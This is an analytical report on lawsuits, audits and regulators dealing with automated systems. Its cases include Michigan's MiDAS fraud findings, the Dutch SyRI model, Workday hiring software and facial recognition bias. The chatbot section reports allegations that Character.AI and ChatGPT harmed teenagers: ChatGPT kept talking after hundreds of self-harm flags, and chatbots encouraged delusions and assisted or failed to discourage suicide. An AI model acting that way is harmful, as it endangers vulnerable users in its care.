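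In *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* (2019), a separate suit against agency officials and contractors, a federal appeals court described the claimants' account of how the system worked. Employers reported wages by the quarter but people claimed benefits by the week, so MiDAS spread each person's wages evenly over the quarter. Suppose a worker earned $6,500 in the first five weeks, lost the job and truthfully reported no income for the other eight. Spread over 13 weeks, the wages come to $500 a week, and MiDAS would treat the worker as having hidden income in eight of them. It then sent a questionnaire, often to an online account the person no longer checked, and could find fraud if no answer arrived within ten days.

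MiDAS also searched six years back, so an accusation could concern benefits from 2007, according to Michigan Public (2017). The state took the money it said people owed from their wages and tax refunds. Jennifer Lord, a lawyer for the claimants, said there were stories of people losing their homes and pleading guilty to crimes they had not committed. One electrician told Bridge Michigan that his wife had cried before Christmas when the state demanded $13,000.

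Early in 2017 the agency settled a federal suit over the accusations and said it was willing to review old cases. It finished the review that August, after examining more than 62,000 fraud findings that nobody had appealed and reversing about 44,000 of them, or 70%, WKAR (2017) reported. The state refunded $20.8 million, and a month earlier it had dropped criminal charges against 186 people. Michigan Building Trades' *Unemployment Agency to issue $20.8M refunds for false jobless fraud* (2017) puts the share reversed at 85%, but the agency's own breakdown shows that this figure applies only to the cases that MiDAS decided alone.

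| Who made the fraud finding | Cases reviewed | Share wrong | Wrong findings, approximately |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiDAS alone | 40,195 | 85% | 34,200 |
| MiDAS with some human involvement | 22,589 | 44% | 9,900 |
| All | 62,784 | 70% | 44,100 |

Accusations involving officials were wrong less often, either because the officials caught errors or because they handled easier cases, but they still approved many false ones. The percentages are shares of accusations, like the false-alert share of a camera system, so they do not show how often MiDAS accused an honest claimant. They also leave out everyone who appealed. Many of those people presumably had good grounds, so the true share of wrong findings may have been higher.

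### Nine years to a settlement

The class action for compensation, *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency*, began in 2015. The claimants said the state had violated due process by seizing their property without first giving them a fair chance to answer the accusation. By December 2016 the state had admitted errors and refunded $5.4 million to 2,571 people, but it kept fighting the case.

The dispute reached the Michigan Supreme Court twice. People who want to sue the state must give notice within six months, and the state argued that this period began with its fraud notices, which many claimants had never seen. In 2019 the court held that it began on the day the state took the money. In the summer of 2022 the court ruled that the claimants could recover money for the violation of their rights, Michigan Public (2022) reported. The attorney general, Dana Nessel, then agreed to pay $20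 million, saying that all the legal issues "have been decided", according to the State of Michigan (2022). A judge gave final approval in January 2024, nearly nine years after the suit began, Bridge Michigan reported.

The deadline ruling let the case proceed but reduced the number of people who could benefit. To qualify for the settlement, people needed a fraud finding from between October 2013 and August 2015 and a seizure on or after 9 March 2015, according to a newspaper report in the AI Incident Database. That cutoff was six months before the suit began, and a worker whose wages the state had first seized two weeks before the cutoff got nothing. About 3,000 people shared the settlement, compared with the 49,910 people whose cases the agency reviewed.

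The payment was fairly good for those who qualified, averaging about $6,700 each before lawyers' fees. Carr (2024), in *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency’s Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*, says the state would return more than 100% of what it had falsely claimed from them. But the agency's own review returned slightly more money in total, to far more people, within months. The review followed one lawsuit and took place under pressure from another, so the courts deserve some of the credit. The public would probably never have learned the 70% figure, though, if officials had not been willing to reopen every file. The class action could succeed without establishing an error rate, because accusing people without a hearing is unlawful even if most of them are guilty.

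### The Dutch risk model nobody could see

The Dutch government used SyRI (*Systeem Risico Indicatie*) to decide whom to investigate for fraud in benefits, allowances and taxes. SyRI combined records from several public bodies and flagged people or addresses as higher risk. An official still had to investigate, so SyRI by itself did not take away anyone's benefits. Civil society groups, including Privacy First, sued the state over the law that permitted its use.

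The state would not disclose SyRI's risk model or indicators, arguing that people could adjust their behaviour to avoid detection. It said that SyRI did not use self-learning software, but the judges could not check this. It therefore remains unclear whether SyRI was simple automation, like MiDAS, or something more sophisticated.

On 5 February 2020 The Hague District Court ruled that the SyRI legislation breached Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights (*SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights*, 2020). Fighting fraud was a legitimate purpose, but the state also had to show that the intrusion was necessary and proportionate. According to Rechtenadvies (2020), a legal blog, the judges could not conclude that it was without some insight into the risk model and indicators, or at least further legal safeguards to make up for the secrecy.

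The claimants won mainly because a state that interferes with private life has to justify doing so. The gap in the evidence, which the state had created, therefore counted against the state. If the claimants had needed to prove that SyRI was biased, they would have lost for lack of evidence. Philip Alston, then the UN's special rapporteur on extreme poverty, had told the court that the system threatened human rights "in particular for the poorest", as ASIL records. But the judges did not find that SyRI had unfairly picked out poor people or immigrants, and they had no means of finding out whether it had.

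The state's worry about fraudsters was reasonable, since a tax office that published its exact audit triggers would catch fewer people. But the ruling did not require full publication. It left room for other safeguards, and an independent expert who examined each model in confidence might well have been enough.

According to Privacy First, the government did not appeal, and Rotterdam and some other municipalities had already stopped using SyRI in 2019 under pressure from the lawsuit. The group also says the court told the government to stop profiling citizens through large-scale data analysis. The court's own summary is narrower and concerns the SyRI legislation, so the government could try again with a better law. The case did not reveal the risk model, so there is no Dutch figure equivalent to Michigan's 70%.

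### A visa tool withdrawn before the hearing

From 2015 the UK Home Office used a "streaming tool" that rated visa applications red, amber or green. According to Monckton Chambers, whose barristers acted against the Home Office, applicants with "suspect" nationalities got a higher risk score, and officials examined their applications more sceptically, took longer over them and were much more likely to refuse them. The tool was again simple automation that sorted applications by rules, and officials made the final decisions.

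The Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants (JCWI), a charity, applied for judicial review with the support of Foxglove, a legal non-profit. According to Relocate Magazine, government lawyers admitted during the case that the Home Office kept a confidential list of nationalities that automatically received a red rating. The admission was the claim's most useful result, because refused applicants would have had no way to know that their nationality had determined how closely they were scrutinised.

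Foxglove's director, Cori Crider, also complained of "racist feedback loops". Suppose that 10% of applicants from each of two countries should be refused a visa. Officials check applicants from the red-rated country closely and refuse 15%, including some who should have been accepted. They check applicants from the green-rated country less closely and refuse 5%. If the Home Office then uses refusal rates to decide which countries are risky, the red-rated country will look three times as risky as the other and keep its rating, although its applicants were no different. The refusal rates would seem to confirm the tool's ratings, but would partly be a result of them.

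JCWI argued that the tool was irrational and discriminatory under the Equality Act 2010, according to UK Human Rights Blog's *Government Scraps Immigration “Streaming Tool” before Judicial Review* (2020). The Home Office might have answered the discrimination claim by arguing that the Act lets ministers authorise some differences of treatment by nationality in immigration. A ruling on whether that power could cover a secret list applied by software would have been important.

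The case ended without a ruling. On 3 August 2020 the Home Office wrote that it would stop using the tool, assess how a replacement would affect equality and data protection, and finish the redesign by 30 October, according to Statewatch. The Home Office told the press that it did not accept JCWI's allegations (Euronews, 2020).

SCL's *Home Office to change “visa-streaming” algorithm* (2020) noted that JCWI called this the UK's first successful court challenge to an algorithmic decision system. It was a success for visa applicants, who did not have to wait nine years. But the Home Office conceded by letter, so there was no judgment. The Court of Appeal decided *Bridges*, the Cardiff case, eight days later. A claimant who objects to another sorting tool can cite that judgment but gets no legal help from JCWI's victory. The Home Office also avoided having to explain in open court which countries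 were on the list, who had put them there and how many people it had refused as a result.

### Whether a software vendor can answer for hiring

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs through software made by Workday and says that every employer rejected him. He submitted one application at 12:55 a.m. and received a rejection within an hour. Another job apparently matched the contract work he was already doing at the same firm. In February 2023 he sued Workday instead of the employers because all the rejections involved its software.

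Workday replied that it only supplies software. The federal laws against discrimination in hiring apply to employers, employment agencies and "any agent" of an employer. In *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (2024), Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California ruled in July that Workday could be an agent. Employers traditionally decide whom to reject and whom to interview. She held that if they hand that function to another company, that company is answerable for how it carries out the work, whether it uses staff or software. She rejected Mobley's alternative argument that Workday was an employment agency, because he had not shown that it finds candidates for employers.

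Lin tested the argument on a hypothetical vendor whose tool screens out graduates of historically Black colleges without the employers' knowledge. The employers would not have intended to discriminate, so if the law did not cover the vendor, nobody would be liable for intentional discrimination. This is a convincing reason for the ruling. On Lin's reading, Congress had already closed this gap by including "agent" in the definition of an employer.

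Under the ruling, software that merely carries out an employer's own criteria does not make its supplier an agent. Lin compared such software to a spreadsheet that an employer uses to sort applicants by age. Workday says its products are much closer to the spreadsheet, and that customers control how they sort, review and reject applicants. Mobley says the products use machine learning to recommend some candidates over others. Because Lin had to assume that his allegations were true, she decided that a vendor like the one he describes can be liable, but not whether Workday is such a vendor.

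She dismissed his claim that Workday intended to discriminate. That left his claim of disparate impact, which means that a practice that looks neutral puts one group at a disadvantage and the defendant cannot justify it. A claimant does not have to prove motive but must show the disparity and what caused it, which in practice takes statistics.

### From one applicant to 15,000

In May 2025 Lin provisionally let Mobley's age claim go ahead as a collective action, which people over 40 can choose to join. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) describes one of the tools in question, Candidate Skills Match. The tool, which employers can switch off, extracts skills from a job advertisement and an application, compares them and reports the match to the employer as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low".

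The collective covers people who have applied for jobs since 24 September 2020 and whose applications Workday's AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened but did not recommend. Workday objected that employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software in that time and that hundreds of millions of people might be invited to join the suit. Lin answered that the alleged scale of the discrimination was no reason not to tell people about the case. She applied a lenient standard at this stage and expected to reconsider the decision after both sides had exchanged evidence. That July she also refused to exclude people screened by HiredScore, a product Workday had acquired in 2024, as Bloomberg Law's *Judge Denies Workday’s Bid to Narrow AI-Powered Age Bias Claims* (2025) reported.

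Mobley had early support from the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal regulator for discrimination at work. The agency later deleted its guidance on AI, and in April 2025 the president ordered agencies to stop enforcing disparate-impact rules, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025). The regulator best placed to investigate the same question has largely withdrawn, so the private lawsuit has become more important than anyone probably intended.

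In March 2026 Lin held that job applicants, not only employees, may bring disparate-impact claims over age, HR Dive reported. In June she let claims under California law proceed because Workday allegedly designs and runs its tools there, according to Maatman, Brown and Underwood in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*. This could affect many other software companies, since so many are based in California. She also revived the disability claim of a woman with asthma, a cancer survivor, who says the screening penalised gaps for medical leave. She dismissed one of the race claims and the argument that Workday was liable because it uses the tools for its own hiring, according to HR Dive.

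On 14 September the plaintiffs asked the judge to certify nationwide classes for race, sex, age and disability. On 10 November Workday opposed the request and asked her to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people had joined. The hearing is on 9 March 2027.

### What the plaintiffs have not been able to measure

After more than three years, nobody has publicly shown whether Workday's software rates older people lower. Workday's lawyers say the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data Workday handed over contains no ages, and declined to give an opinion on causation, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of the company's filings, *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026).

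The missing calculation is simple. Here it is with invented numbers for one tool:

| Applicants | Scored by the tool | Rated "strong" or "good" | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 40 | 60,000 | 24,000 | 40% |
| 40 and over | 40,000 | 12,000 | 30% |

The older group's share is 75% of the younger group's. Under federal guidelines on race and sex discrimination, a ratio below 80% is a warning sign but not proof. The plaintiffs would then have to address other explanations, such as a difference in the skills that older applicants list. But they cannot fill in the first column without ages. Lin suggested in 2025 that graduation years could stand in for age, as they had in an earlier case against Google. Workday's account does not make clear why the expert did not try this.

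Workday may already have some of the answers in its bias-testing data, but in mid-2026 a judge ruled that attorney-client privilege meant it did not have to hand the data over, Law360 reported. Privilege keeps communications with lawyers confidential so that clients can get frank advice. The rule is sensible in general, and companies might test less if every result could be used against them. But it also lets a company have its lawyers commission a bias test, then use a good result in its marketing or withhold a bad one.

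Workday makes one strong argument about the collective, that there is no evidence the challenged software scored most of the people who joined. By its count, only 112 of the employers named in the plaintiffs' declarations had switched on a challenged feature, and nearly 500 had not. If that count is right, many of them may never have been scored.

It draws a weaker conclusion from the same count, that the software made no difference, because applicants describe the same rejection or silence from both groups of employers. Employers using Workday made about 27 million job offers from 356 million applications in 2024, according to Columbus' BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026), so more than nine in ten applications fail. Even if the software halved older applicants' chances from 8% to 4%, nearly all of them would still describe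 rejection or silence.

The same figures make Mobley's record look only slightly suspicious. If each of his 100 applications had the average 7.6% chance of success, the probability of failing every time would be about 1 in 2,700. But an applicant who is a poor fit for one job is often a poor fit for similar ones, so his chances were not independent. And among the many millions of people who use the software, thousands would do as badly by chance alone.

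### Why companies are harder to question

Ed Bridges won part of his case against South Wales Police by showing that the force had never checked its software for bias. The public sector equality duty does not bind Workday, an American software company, so Mobley has to prove that the bias exists. Secrecy therefore helps Workday, because any gap in the evidence weakens his case. In the SyRI case, secrecy counted against the Dutch state, which had to justify its system and lost partly because it would not explain it.

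In discovery, a company can resist handing over documents by arguing that they reveal trade secrets, and judges often compromise by letting the other side's lawyers read them in confidence. That may be enough to decide the case, but outsiders still learn little about whether the product is safe.

Companies can also use contracts to stay out of court. Many terms of service require customers to take disputes, usually one by one, to a private arbitrator, whose decision is normally confidential and sets no precedent. Almost everyone who uses a chatbot has clicked to accept such terms of service, unlike a passer-by scanned by a police camera. Courts do not always enforce arbitration clauses. Bot Mutiny reported that a federal judge refused to send customers of xAI, the maker of the chatbot Grok, to arbitration over automatically renewing subscriptions because the sign-up page did not display the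 terms conspicuously enough. Companies could presumably fix that with a bigger notice and a tick box.

People who sue technology companies mostly rely on product liability and consumer protection law rather than public-law duties. Product liability makes a manufacturer pay for injuries caused by a defective design or a missing warning, in many states even if the manufacturer was not careless. Consumer protection law forbids companies to mislead customers or treat them unfairly. Both developed around physical goods and advertisements. Plaintiffs are now trying to apply them to chatbots, which use machine learning and can produce replies that nobody at the company wrote or foresaw.

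### Deaths and chatbots

Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies in October 2024 after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide. He had spent months talking to fictional characters on the company's app, Character.AI. She also sued Google, which had close ties to the company. The defendants argued that the chatbot's replies were speech protected by the First Amendment and that the app was a service, not a product.

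In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims go ahead. She was not prepared to hold, at that early stage, that the chatbot's output was speech. She allowed product liability claims over faults in the app's design, such as the failure to check users' ages, but not over the content of the conversations as such. This distinction is useful but will be hard to apply in practice, because training a model to be agreeable is a design choice that shows up only in what the model writes.

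The ruling was the most important early test of these claims, but it decided only whether they were legally possible. Character Technologies and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families in January 2026, before a jury had heard any evidence. As with the Detroit arrests, settling spared the families a trial and left the central question open. While the suits were pending, Character Technologies announced that it would stop under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its characters, and it made that change without a court order.

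The parents of Adam Raine, who died at 16 in April 2025, sued OpenAI that August over his conversations with ChatGPT. They had found the conversations on his phone, so they began with much better evidence than most plaintiffs. In *Raine v. OpenAI* (2025), they allege that OpenAI's moderation software flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, yet the conversations continued. In an amended complaint, they add that the company twice relaxed its instructions to the model about suicide in the year before he died, which they traced through OpenAI's published guidelines. Neither allegation shows what people inside the company knew or discussed. That evidence would have to come from internal messages and test results, which no court had ordered OpenAI to produce when the family filed the two complaints.

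OpenAI answered in November 2025 that he had broken its terms of use, which barred under-18s from using ChatGPT without a parent's consent and barred everyone from bypassing its safety measures. It also said that ChatGPT had urged him more than 100 times to seek help. This is a real defence on causation, the hardest part of any claim over a suicide. But it also hurts the company's case, because the repeated urging shows that ChatGPT had evidently detected a problem, and the family's complaint is that OpenAI did so little about it. The terms of use are a weaker defence, because a manufacturer normally has to allow for foreseeable misuse, and it is easy to foresee that teenagers will ignore an age limit.

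In a suit against Google over a 13-year-old girl's use of its chatbot, Gemini, her lawyers built the complaint from her school's logs of what she typed on a school laptop, according to Bot Mutiny. The logs include Gemini's replies only where she pasted or repeated them, and Google is withholding the rest, according to the complaint. The Raines could quote both sides of a conversation because they had access to an unlocked phone. A family without such access has to persuade a judge to order disclosure before it can say with any confidence what the chatbot told the child.

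"Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI" (Tech Policy Press, October 2026) reports that the attorneys general of eight states sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, following a suit by Florida in June. They allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not, and that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says it has "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with the states on rules for the whole industry. The company also faces more than a dozen private suits.

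An attorney general who sues for deception generally has to prove that OpenAI misled the public about its product, not that ChatGPT caused a particular death. OpenAI also cannot use terms that a state's residents accepted to force the state into arbitration. The states will still need to show what OpenAI knew when it made its safety claims, which requires the same internal records that the families need. The eight-state suit is less than two months old, and OpenAI has not yet had to defend its safety claims at trial.

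## Courts, audits and regulators compared on the same faults, 2019 to 2026

The families suing OpenAI and the job applicants suing Workday need records that only the companies hold. Facial recognition software is easier to check from outside because anyone with the software and photos of known people can count its mistakes. Government laboratories have done so several times since 2019, and regulators have investigated some of the police forces that people have sued.

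### What NIST counted

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests facial recognition software that developers submit voluntarily. In December 2019 it published a study of how errors differed by race, sex, age and country of birth. The study covered 189 algorithms from 99 developers, according to Biometric Update's *NIST report tackles issue of bias in facial biometrics*, and used more than 18 million photographs from government files.

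NIST found that the rate of false matches, in which software matches two different people and can implicate an innocent person, often varied between groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100. The rate at which software failed to match two pictures of the same person often varied by a factor of less than three. In good-quality photographs from immigration applications, false matches were most common for West African, East African and East Asian people and least common for Eastern Europeans.

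The study did not look for causes, but NIST noted that some algorithms developed in Asia did not have this large gap between Asian and white faces, which suggests that the choice of training photographs affects the gap.

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a technology think tank, argued in *The Critics Were Wrong* (2020) that critics were making too much of the results. It looked at the 17 most accurate algorithms for comparing one photograph with another, at settings that gave white men a false-match rate of 0.01%. More than half had rates of 0.03% or lower for Black men, Asian men and white women. ITIF was right that the best products make few mistakes and that police can choose to buy them. But 0.03% is still three times 0.01%, which means many more false matches when police compare one picture with millions.

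ITIF also pointed out that at least six of the most accurate search algorithms produced more false matches for Black men than for white men at one threshold and fewer at another. That reversal is a good reason to test software at the threshold the police use.

Accuracy gaps between demographic groups have not disappeared. NIST keeps a running table of results in *FRTE Demographics*. Citing the Federation of American Scientists, CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026) reports that the top system as of March 2025 was 358 times as likely to produce a false match for a West African woman over 65 as for an Eastern European man between 35 and 50. Comparing two extremes overstates the typical gap, but it shows that a product can lead on average accuracy and still do far worse on some people.

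NIST cannot tell police departments which software to buy, and it cannot examine how officers use the software. It published its 2019 study three weeks before Detroit police arrested Robert Williams. Four and a half years later, his settlement required the department to teach its detectives about such research.

### The test before the Welsh cameras restarted

In 2020 the Court of Appeal faulted South Wales Police for never checking its software for bias. The Metropolitan Police obtained Home Office money the following August for a test, and the two forces hired the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute (National Physical Laboratory, 2023). According to the police summary, *Operational Testing of Facial Recognition Technology* (2023), the forces already knew from NIST's work that their NEC algorithm performed well and wanted to test it in operational conditions.

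The laboratory estimated one false alert for about every 6,000 passers-by at a threshold of 0.6 with a watchlist of 10,000. It found no statistically significant difference in false alerts between racial groups at these settings. The same software produced significantly more false alerts for Black volunteers at lower thresholds, so the laboratory recommended 0.6 or higher.

A higher threshold can reduce bias, but it can also make bias harder to detect. Suppose that equal numbers of Black and white volunteers walk past a camera, and the software produces 40 false alerts for the Black volunteers and ten for the white ones. The police then raise the threshold, and the false alerts fall to four and one. The ratio is still four to one, but software that treated both groups alike would produce at least four of five false alerts for Black volunteers nearly one time in five, so a tester would report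 no significant difference. The police would still have good reason to raise the threshold, because they would wrongly stop far fewer people from both groups.

The Court of Appeal's judgment probably prompted the test. The police published the results on 5 April 2023, the day South Wales Police announced it would start using its cameras again.

### The bias that police chiefs knew about

The National Physical Laboratory later used a similar method on the software that searches the Police National Database. Forces run about 25,000 of these searches a month against some 19 million custody photographs, according to the Home Office. Quinn reported the laboratory's results by race for searches in which the right person was not in the database:

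| Race of the person in the probe image | Searches that returned a wrong person | Per 10,000 such searches |
|---|---|---|
| White | 0.04% | 4 |
| Asian | 4.0% | 400 |
| Black | 5.5% | 550 |

At certain settings, the software returned the wrong people for Black women almost 100 times as often as for white women, according to Wilding and Boffey's *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*. CaraComp's *AI Facial Recognition Bias* (2026) puts the error rate for Black women at 9.9%, the highest for any group.

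The Home Office and the police would not tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold forces were using. But the Home Office says that at the police setting the software finds the right person over 99% of the time if that person is on file. In the laboratory's overall results, the software reached that rate only at thresholds of about 0.80 or lower. The racial figures are also roughly in line with the overall rate of 2.7% at 0.80, so they probably describe something close to normal police practice.

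The Home Office said the bias arose "in a limited set of circumstances". The main one is presumably that the culprit has no photograph in the database, which is not unusual.

Wilding and Boffey found from internal documents that police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024. The National Police Chiefs' Council ordered forces to use a higher threshold, which greatly reduced the bias but also cut the share of searches producing a possible match from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, and the council reversed the order the following month.

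These figures are hard to interpret without knowing how many of the lost matches were correct. In the laboratory, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 removed only about 7% of the software's correct matches, but the forces lost three-quarters of their results. Perhaps most of the lost results showed the wrong people, or perhaps blurry police stills score so much lower than volunteers' photographs that the higher threshold also removed many correct matches. Police chiefs could have checked a sample of lost matches against solved cases before deciding, but nobody has published such a check. Pete Fussey, a former independent reviewer of the Metropolitan Police's use of facial recognition, called convenience "a weak argument for overriding fundamental rights".

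Ministers heard about the bias in October 2024 and the Home Office had the final report in April 2025, according to a government answer in Parallel Parliament's *Police*. The data protection regulator learned of it only in late November 2025, about 14 months after the police chiefs did, and the public found out a week later. In ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), the regulator's deputy commissioner, Emily Keaney, said it was disappointing not to have learned sooner "despite regular engagement with the Home Office and police bodies". The elected commissioners who oversee local police forces concluded in a statement from their association, APCC, that police had deployed the technology "without adequate safeguards".

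Home Office tests in 2022 had already found more false matches for women and differences between racial groups. The government had expected a replacement algorithm to be in use in 2026, but in November that year the Home Office said forces could start introducing it in 2027.

### Ten false alerts in London

The Metropolitan Police publishes the results of its live facial recognition deployments. In the year to September 2025, it scanned more than three million faces and recorded ten false alerts, a rate of 0.0003%. The force said in its annual report that eight of the ten people wrongly flagged were Black.

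Black people make up about one in seven Londoners, though the crowds scanned may have been different. Even if half the passers-by had been Black, unbiased software would have produced eight or more false alerts for Black people out of ten only about one time in 18. But the watchlist could also explain the result, because the software can only match passers-by to people on the list. A list with many young Black men on it will tend to produce false alerts for other young Black men. To separate the two explanations, the force would need to know the racial make-up of both the crowd and the watchlist, and it could publish the watchlist's make-up without scanning anyone.

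The force publishes these figures, so outsiders can at least examine them. Zoë Garbett, a Green member of the London Assembly, has tracked the deployments herself. *The unchecked expansion of live facial recognition technology in London* (Garbett, 2026) presents her alternative to the force's account.

*Live facial recognition deployment in November 2025* reports that a three-day deployment at the Welsh port of Holyhead scanned 2,038 faces at a threshold of 0.64 and produced no alerts. That is too few faces to show that a force is meeting the College of Policing's suggested limit of 1 false alert per 1,000 faces. Software with a true false-alert rate of 1 in 680 would still produce no false alerts in one out of 20 deployments of that size.

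Essex Police learned more by commissioning a test. Wilding and Booth reported in *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias* that University of Cambridge researchers had 188 actors walk past cameras during real deployments in Chelmsford. The system recognised only about half of the people on the watchlist and recognised Black participants significantly more often than others. A wanted white person was therefore more likely to pass undetected than a wanted Black person, which is a different kind of unfairness from a false alert.

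False alerts were rare, but four of the six people the system misidentified were Black, while Black people made up a quarter of the sample. By chance alone, this would happen about 4% of the time. The force paused its deployments without being ordered to by a court or regulator, worked with its supplier and revised its procedures. It has since said it is ready to start again.

The National Physical Laboratory also tested the technology Essex uses and likewise found that it recognised Black men most often and white men least often, but the difference was not statistically significant. Police forces should be wary of relying on any single test, particularly one whose results favour their software.

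### The Information Commissioner's opinion and audits

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) was investigating the Cardiff and London trials while Ed Bridges's claim was in the High Court. Eight weeks after he lost, the ICO issued a formal opinion for any police force using or considering live facial recognition (ICO, 2019). It called on the government to introduce a binding code of practice. The Commissioner can publish opinions on her own initiative (accompanying investigation report, ICO, 2019), but police do not have to follow them.

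The lawsuit strengthened the Commissioner's opinion. Less than a year later, the Court of Appeal ruled that the police needed clearer rules on watchlists and locations, and ICO (2020) welcomed the judgment as "a useful step". The government then revised the Surveillance Camera Code but did not make it binding, so the Commissioner got only part of what she had asked for.

The ICO published its first audit of police facial recognition in August 2025, five years after Bridges won his appeal. The audit covered South Wales Police and Gwent Police. The ICO's *South Wales Police and Gwent Police Data protection audit report* (2025) explains that the law allows the ICO to impose an audit, but that the two forces agreed to this one. Auditors read policies, interviewed staff, inspected selected records and watched demonstrations. They gave both live and retrospective use the top rating, "high" assurance,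 and made 17 recommendations, mostly about keeping documents accurate and up to date.

The audit was supposed to cover fairness and accuracy, but the published summary contains no error rates. Its list of strengths includes a proper procedure for data protection impact assessments, lawfully obtained watchlist images and clear public notices, all improvements on the practices that Bridges challenged. But neither the strengths nor the areas for improvement cover whether the software makes more mistakes on some groups than on others.

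The Home Office had held the final report on the national database software for four months when the ICO published the audit, but had not told the ICO about it. The audit may not have covered the national tool, since the two Welsh forces also use NEC's software for searches, but an auditor assessing retrospective searches would surely have wanted to know about the bias.

The ICO was "encouraged" by what it found in its audit of police facial recognition, according to Computer Weekly's *ICO publishes summary of police facial recognition audit*. The ICO's *IC-418086-K1W9* (2025) records that the regulator withheld information from the full report when someone later requested it.

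Later audits were less favourable. By August 2026 the ICO had audited five forces and made 107 recommendations, all of which the forces accepted at least in part, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight for staff*. Compliance was weaker for retrospective searches than for live cameras, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Rollouts*. Live use had attracted the lawsuits and most of the publicity, which may partly explain the difference.

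In *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026), the ICO, the data protection regulator, called on every force to test routinely for bias, including bias caused by the make-up of its watchlists. This is good advice and goes further than any British court has, but it is not binding.

### An equality regulator in court, and a pharmacy ban

In 2025 the Equality and Human Rights Commission intervened in Shaun Thompson's claim, arguing that the Metropolitan Police's policy on live facial recognition was unlawful. The High Court rejected this argument the following April. The Commission can also formally assess whether a public body is meeting the equality duty and issue a compliance notice, which a court can enforce. These powers might have been more useful here, because Thompson's claim did not rely on the equality duty.

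The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, imposed a much tougher remedy on the pharmacy chain Rite Aid. The company used facial recognition in hundreds of shops from 2012 to 2020 to spot suspected shoplifters. In December 2023 the FTC alleged that the company had not tested the system's accuracy before using it, and that the system had produced thousands of false matches, more often in shops in mainly Black and Asian areas. Staff had followed or searched customers, including an 11-year-old girl.

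Rite Aid disputed the allegations but accepted an order banning it from using facial recognition for security for five years. It also had to delete the images it had collected and any algorithms developed from them. No British or American court in the police cases has imposed anything as strict. But Rite Aid had switched the system off in 2020, around the time Reuters exposed it. The order came more than three years later, too late to help the customers the company had wrongly accused, and gave them no compensation. The FTC regulates commerce and could not have imposed such an order on a police force.

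### The same faults, channel by channel

The cases in this table are among the best documented for each fault. The times run from when police began using the system to when someone outside the police identified the fault, unless the table gives a different starting point.

| Fault | Who caught it first | How long it took | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| High false-match rate: Cardiff football final | The press, using police figures | 11 months | Very little, because the force had already changed its algorithm |
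| Racial disparity: Police National Database | The National Physical Laboratory | About three years from the 2021 upgrade | Police raised the threshold, then reversed the change; a new algorithm is due in 2027 |
| Deficient DPIA: Cardiff | The Information Commissioner criticised it; the Court of Appeal ruled on different defects | Just over three years to the ruling | The force had to assess the risks again |
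| Loose rules: Cardiff | Bridges's lawyers, then the Court of Appeal | 17 months to the claim, just over three years to the ruling | A revised national code and more detailed police policies |
| Officers ignoring good rules: Detroit | Williams and his lawyers | 15 months from the warning on his search result | Binding rules on line-ups and warrants, four years later |
| Use nobody knows about: Buenos Aires | Inspectors sent by a judge | Just over three years | The cameras stayed off and the courts required an audit |

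The court cases mostly uncovered faults in how people used the software, while the laboratory uncovered the fault in the software itself. None of the regulators was clearly the first to find a fault. But six examples are too few to show how often each channel succeeds. All six also eventually became public, so the sample favours channels that publish what they find.

Other examples favour regulators. In November 2026 the police inspectorate reported that some British officers had relied too heavily on possible matches without enough checks, according to CaraComp. Williams's lawyers had found the same fault in Detroit, but in only one department. The inspectors looked at forces that together ran 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026, 74% of which returned at least one possible match. Because the inspectorate does not depend on individual complaints, it can find a problem that no single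 case would reveal.

The inspectorate was also supposed to find out whether the database bias had affected anyone. But police had not always recorded their searches, so some people could have become suspects with no record of why. A court would face the same problem, as the Buenos Aires judges did with the erased records.

The ICO has also uncovered police use of a platform that the force itself had not approved. Metropolitan Police officers spent 18 months using Auror, where shops share shoplifting reports and CCTV. *Free to use, never approved* (Heaton, 2026) reports that the officers opened about 500 accounts and uploaded personal information about 179 people, three of them children. People who did not know about the uploads could not have brought a case over them. The ICO issued a reprimand and a binding enforcement notice in October 2026 (Muncaster, 2026, *ICO Reprimands Met Over Third-Party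 Data Leak*).

### Who sues

Before people can sue, they have to recognise an injury, hold someone responsible for it and demand a remedy. William Felstiner, Richard Abel and Austin Sarat called these stages naming, blaming and claiming in *The Emergence and Transformation of Disputes* (1980). Many people affected by facial recognition never reach the first stage. If an operator considers someone's photograph as a possible match and rejects it, that person will almost certainly never know.

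Police chiefs may not hear about mistakes either. In November 2025, the National Police Chiefs' Council said in documents that forces had reported no wrongful arrests from searches of the national database. A few months later, Wilding and Booth wrote that police had arrested a man for a burglary in a city 100 miles away that he had never visited, after retrospective facial recognition software wrongly matched him with another person of South Asian heritage. They do not make clear whether police had searched the national database, but the council's figure covered only wrongful arrests that forces had noticed and reported.

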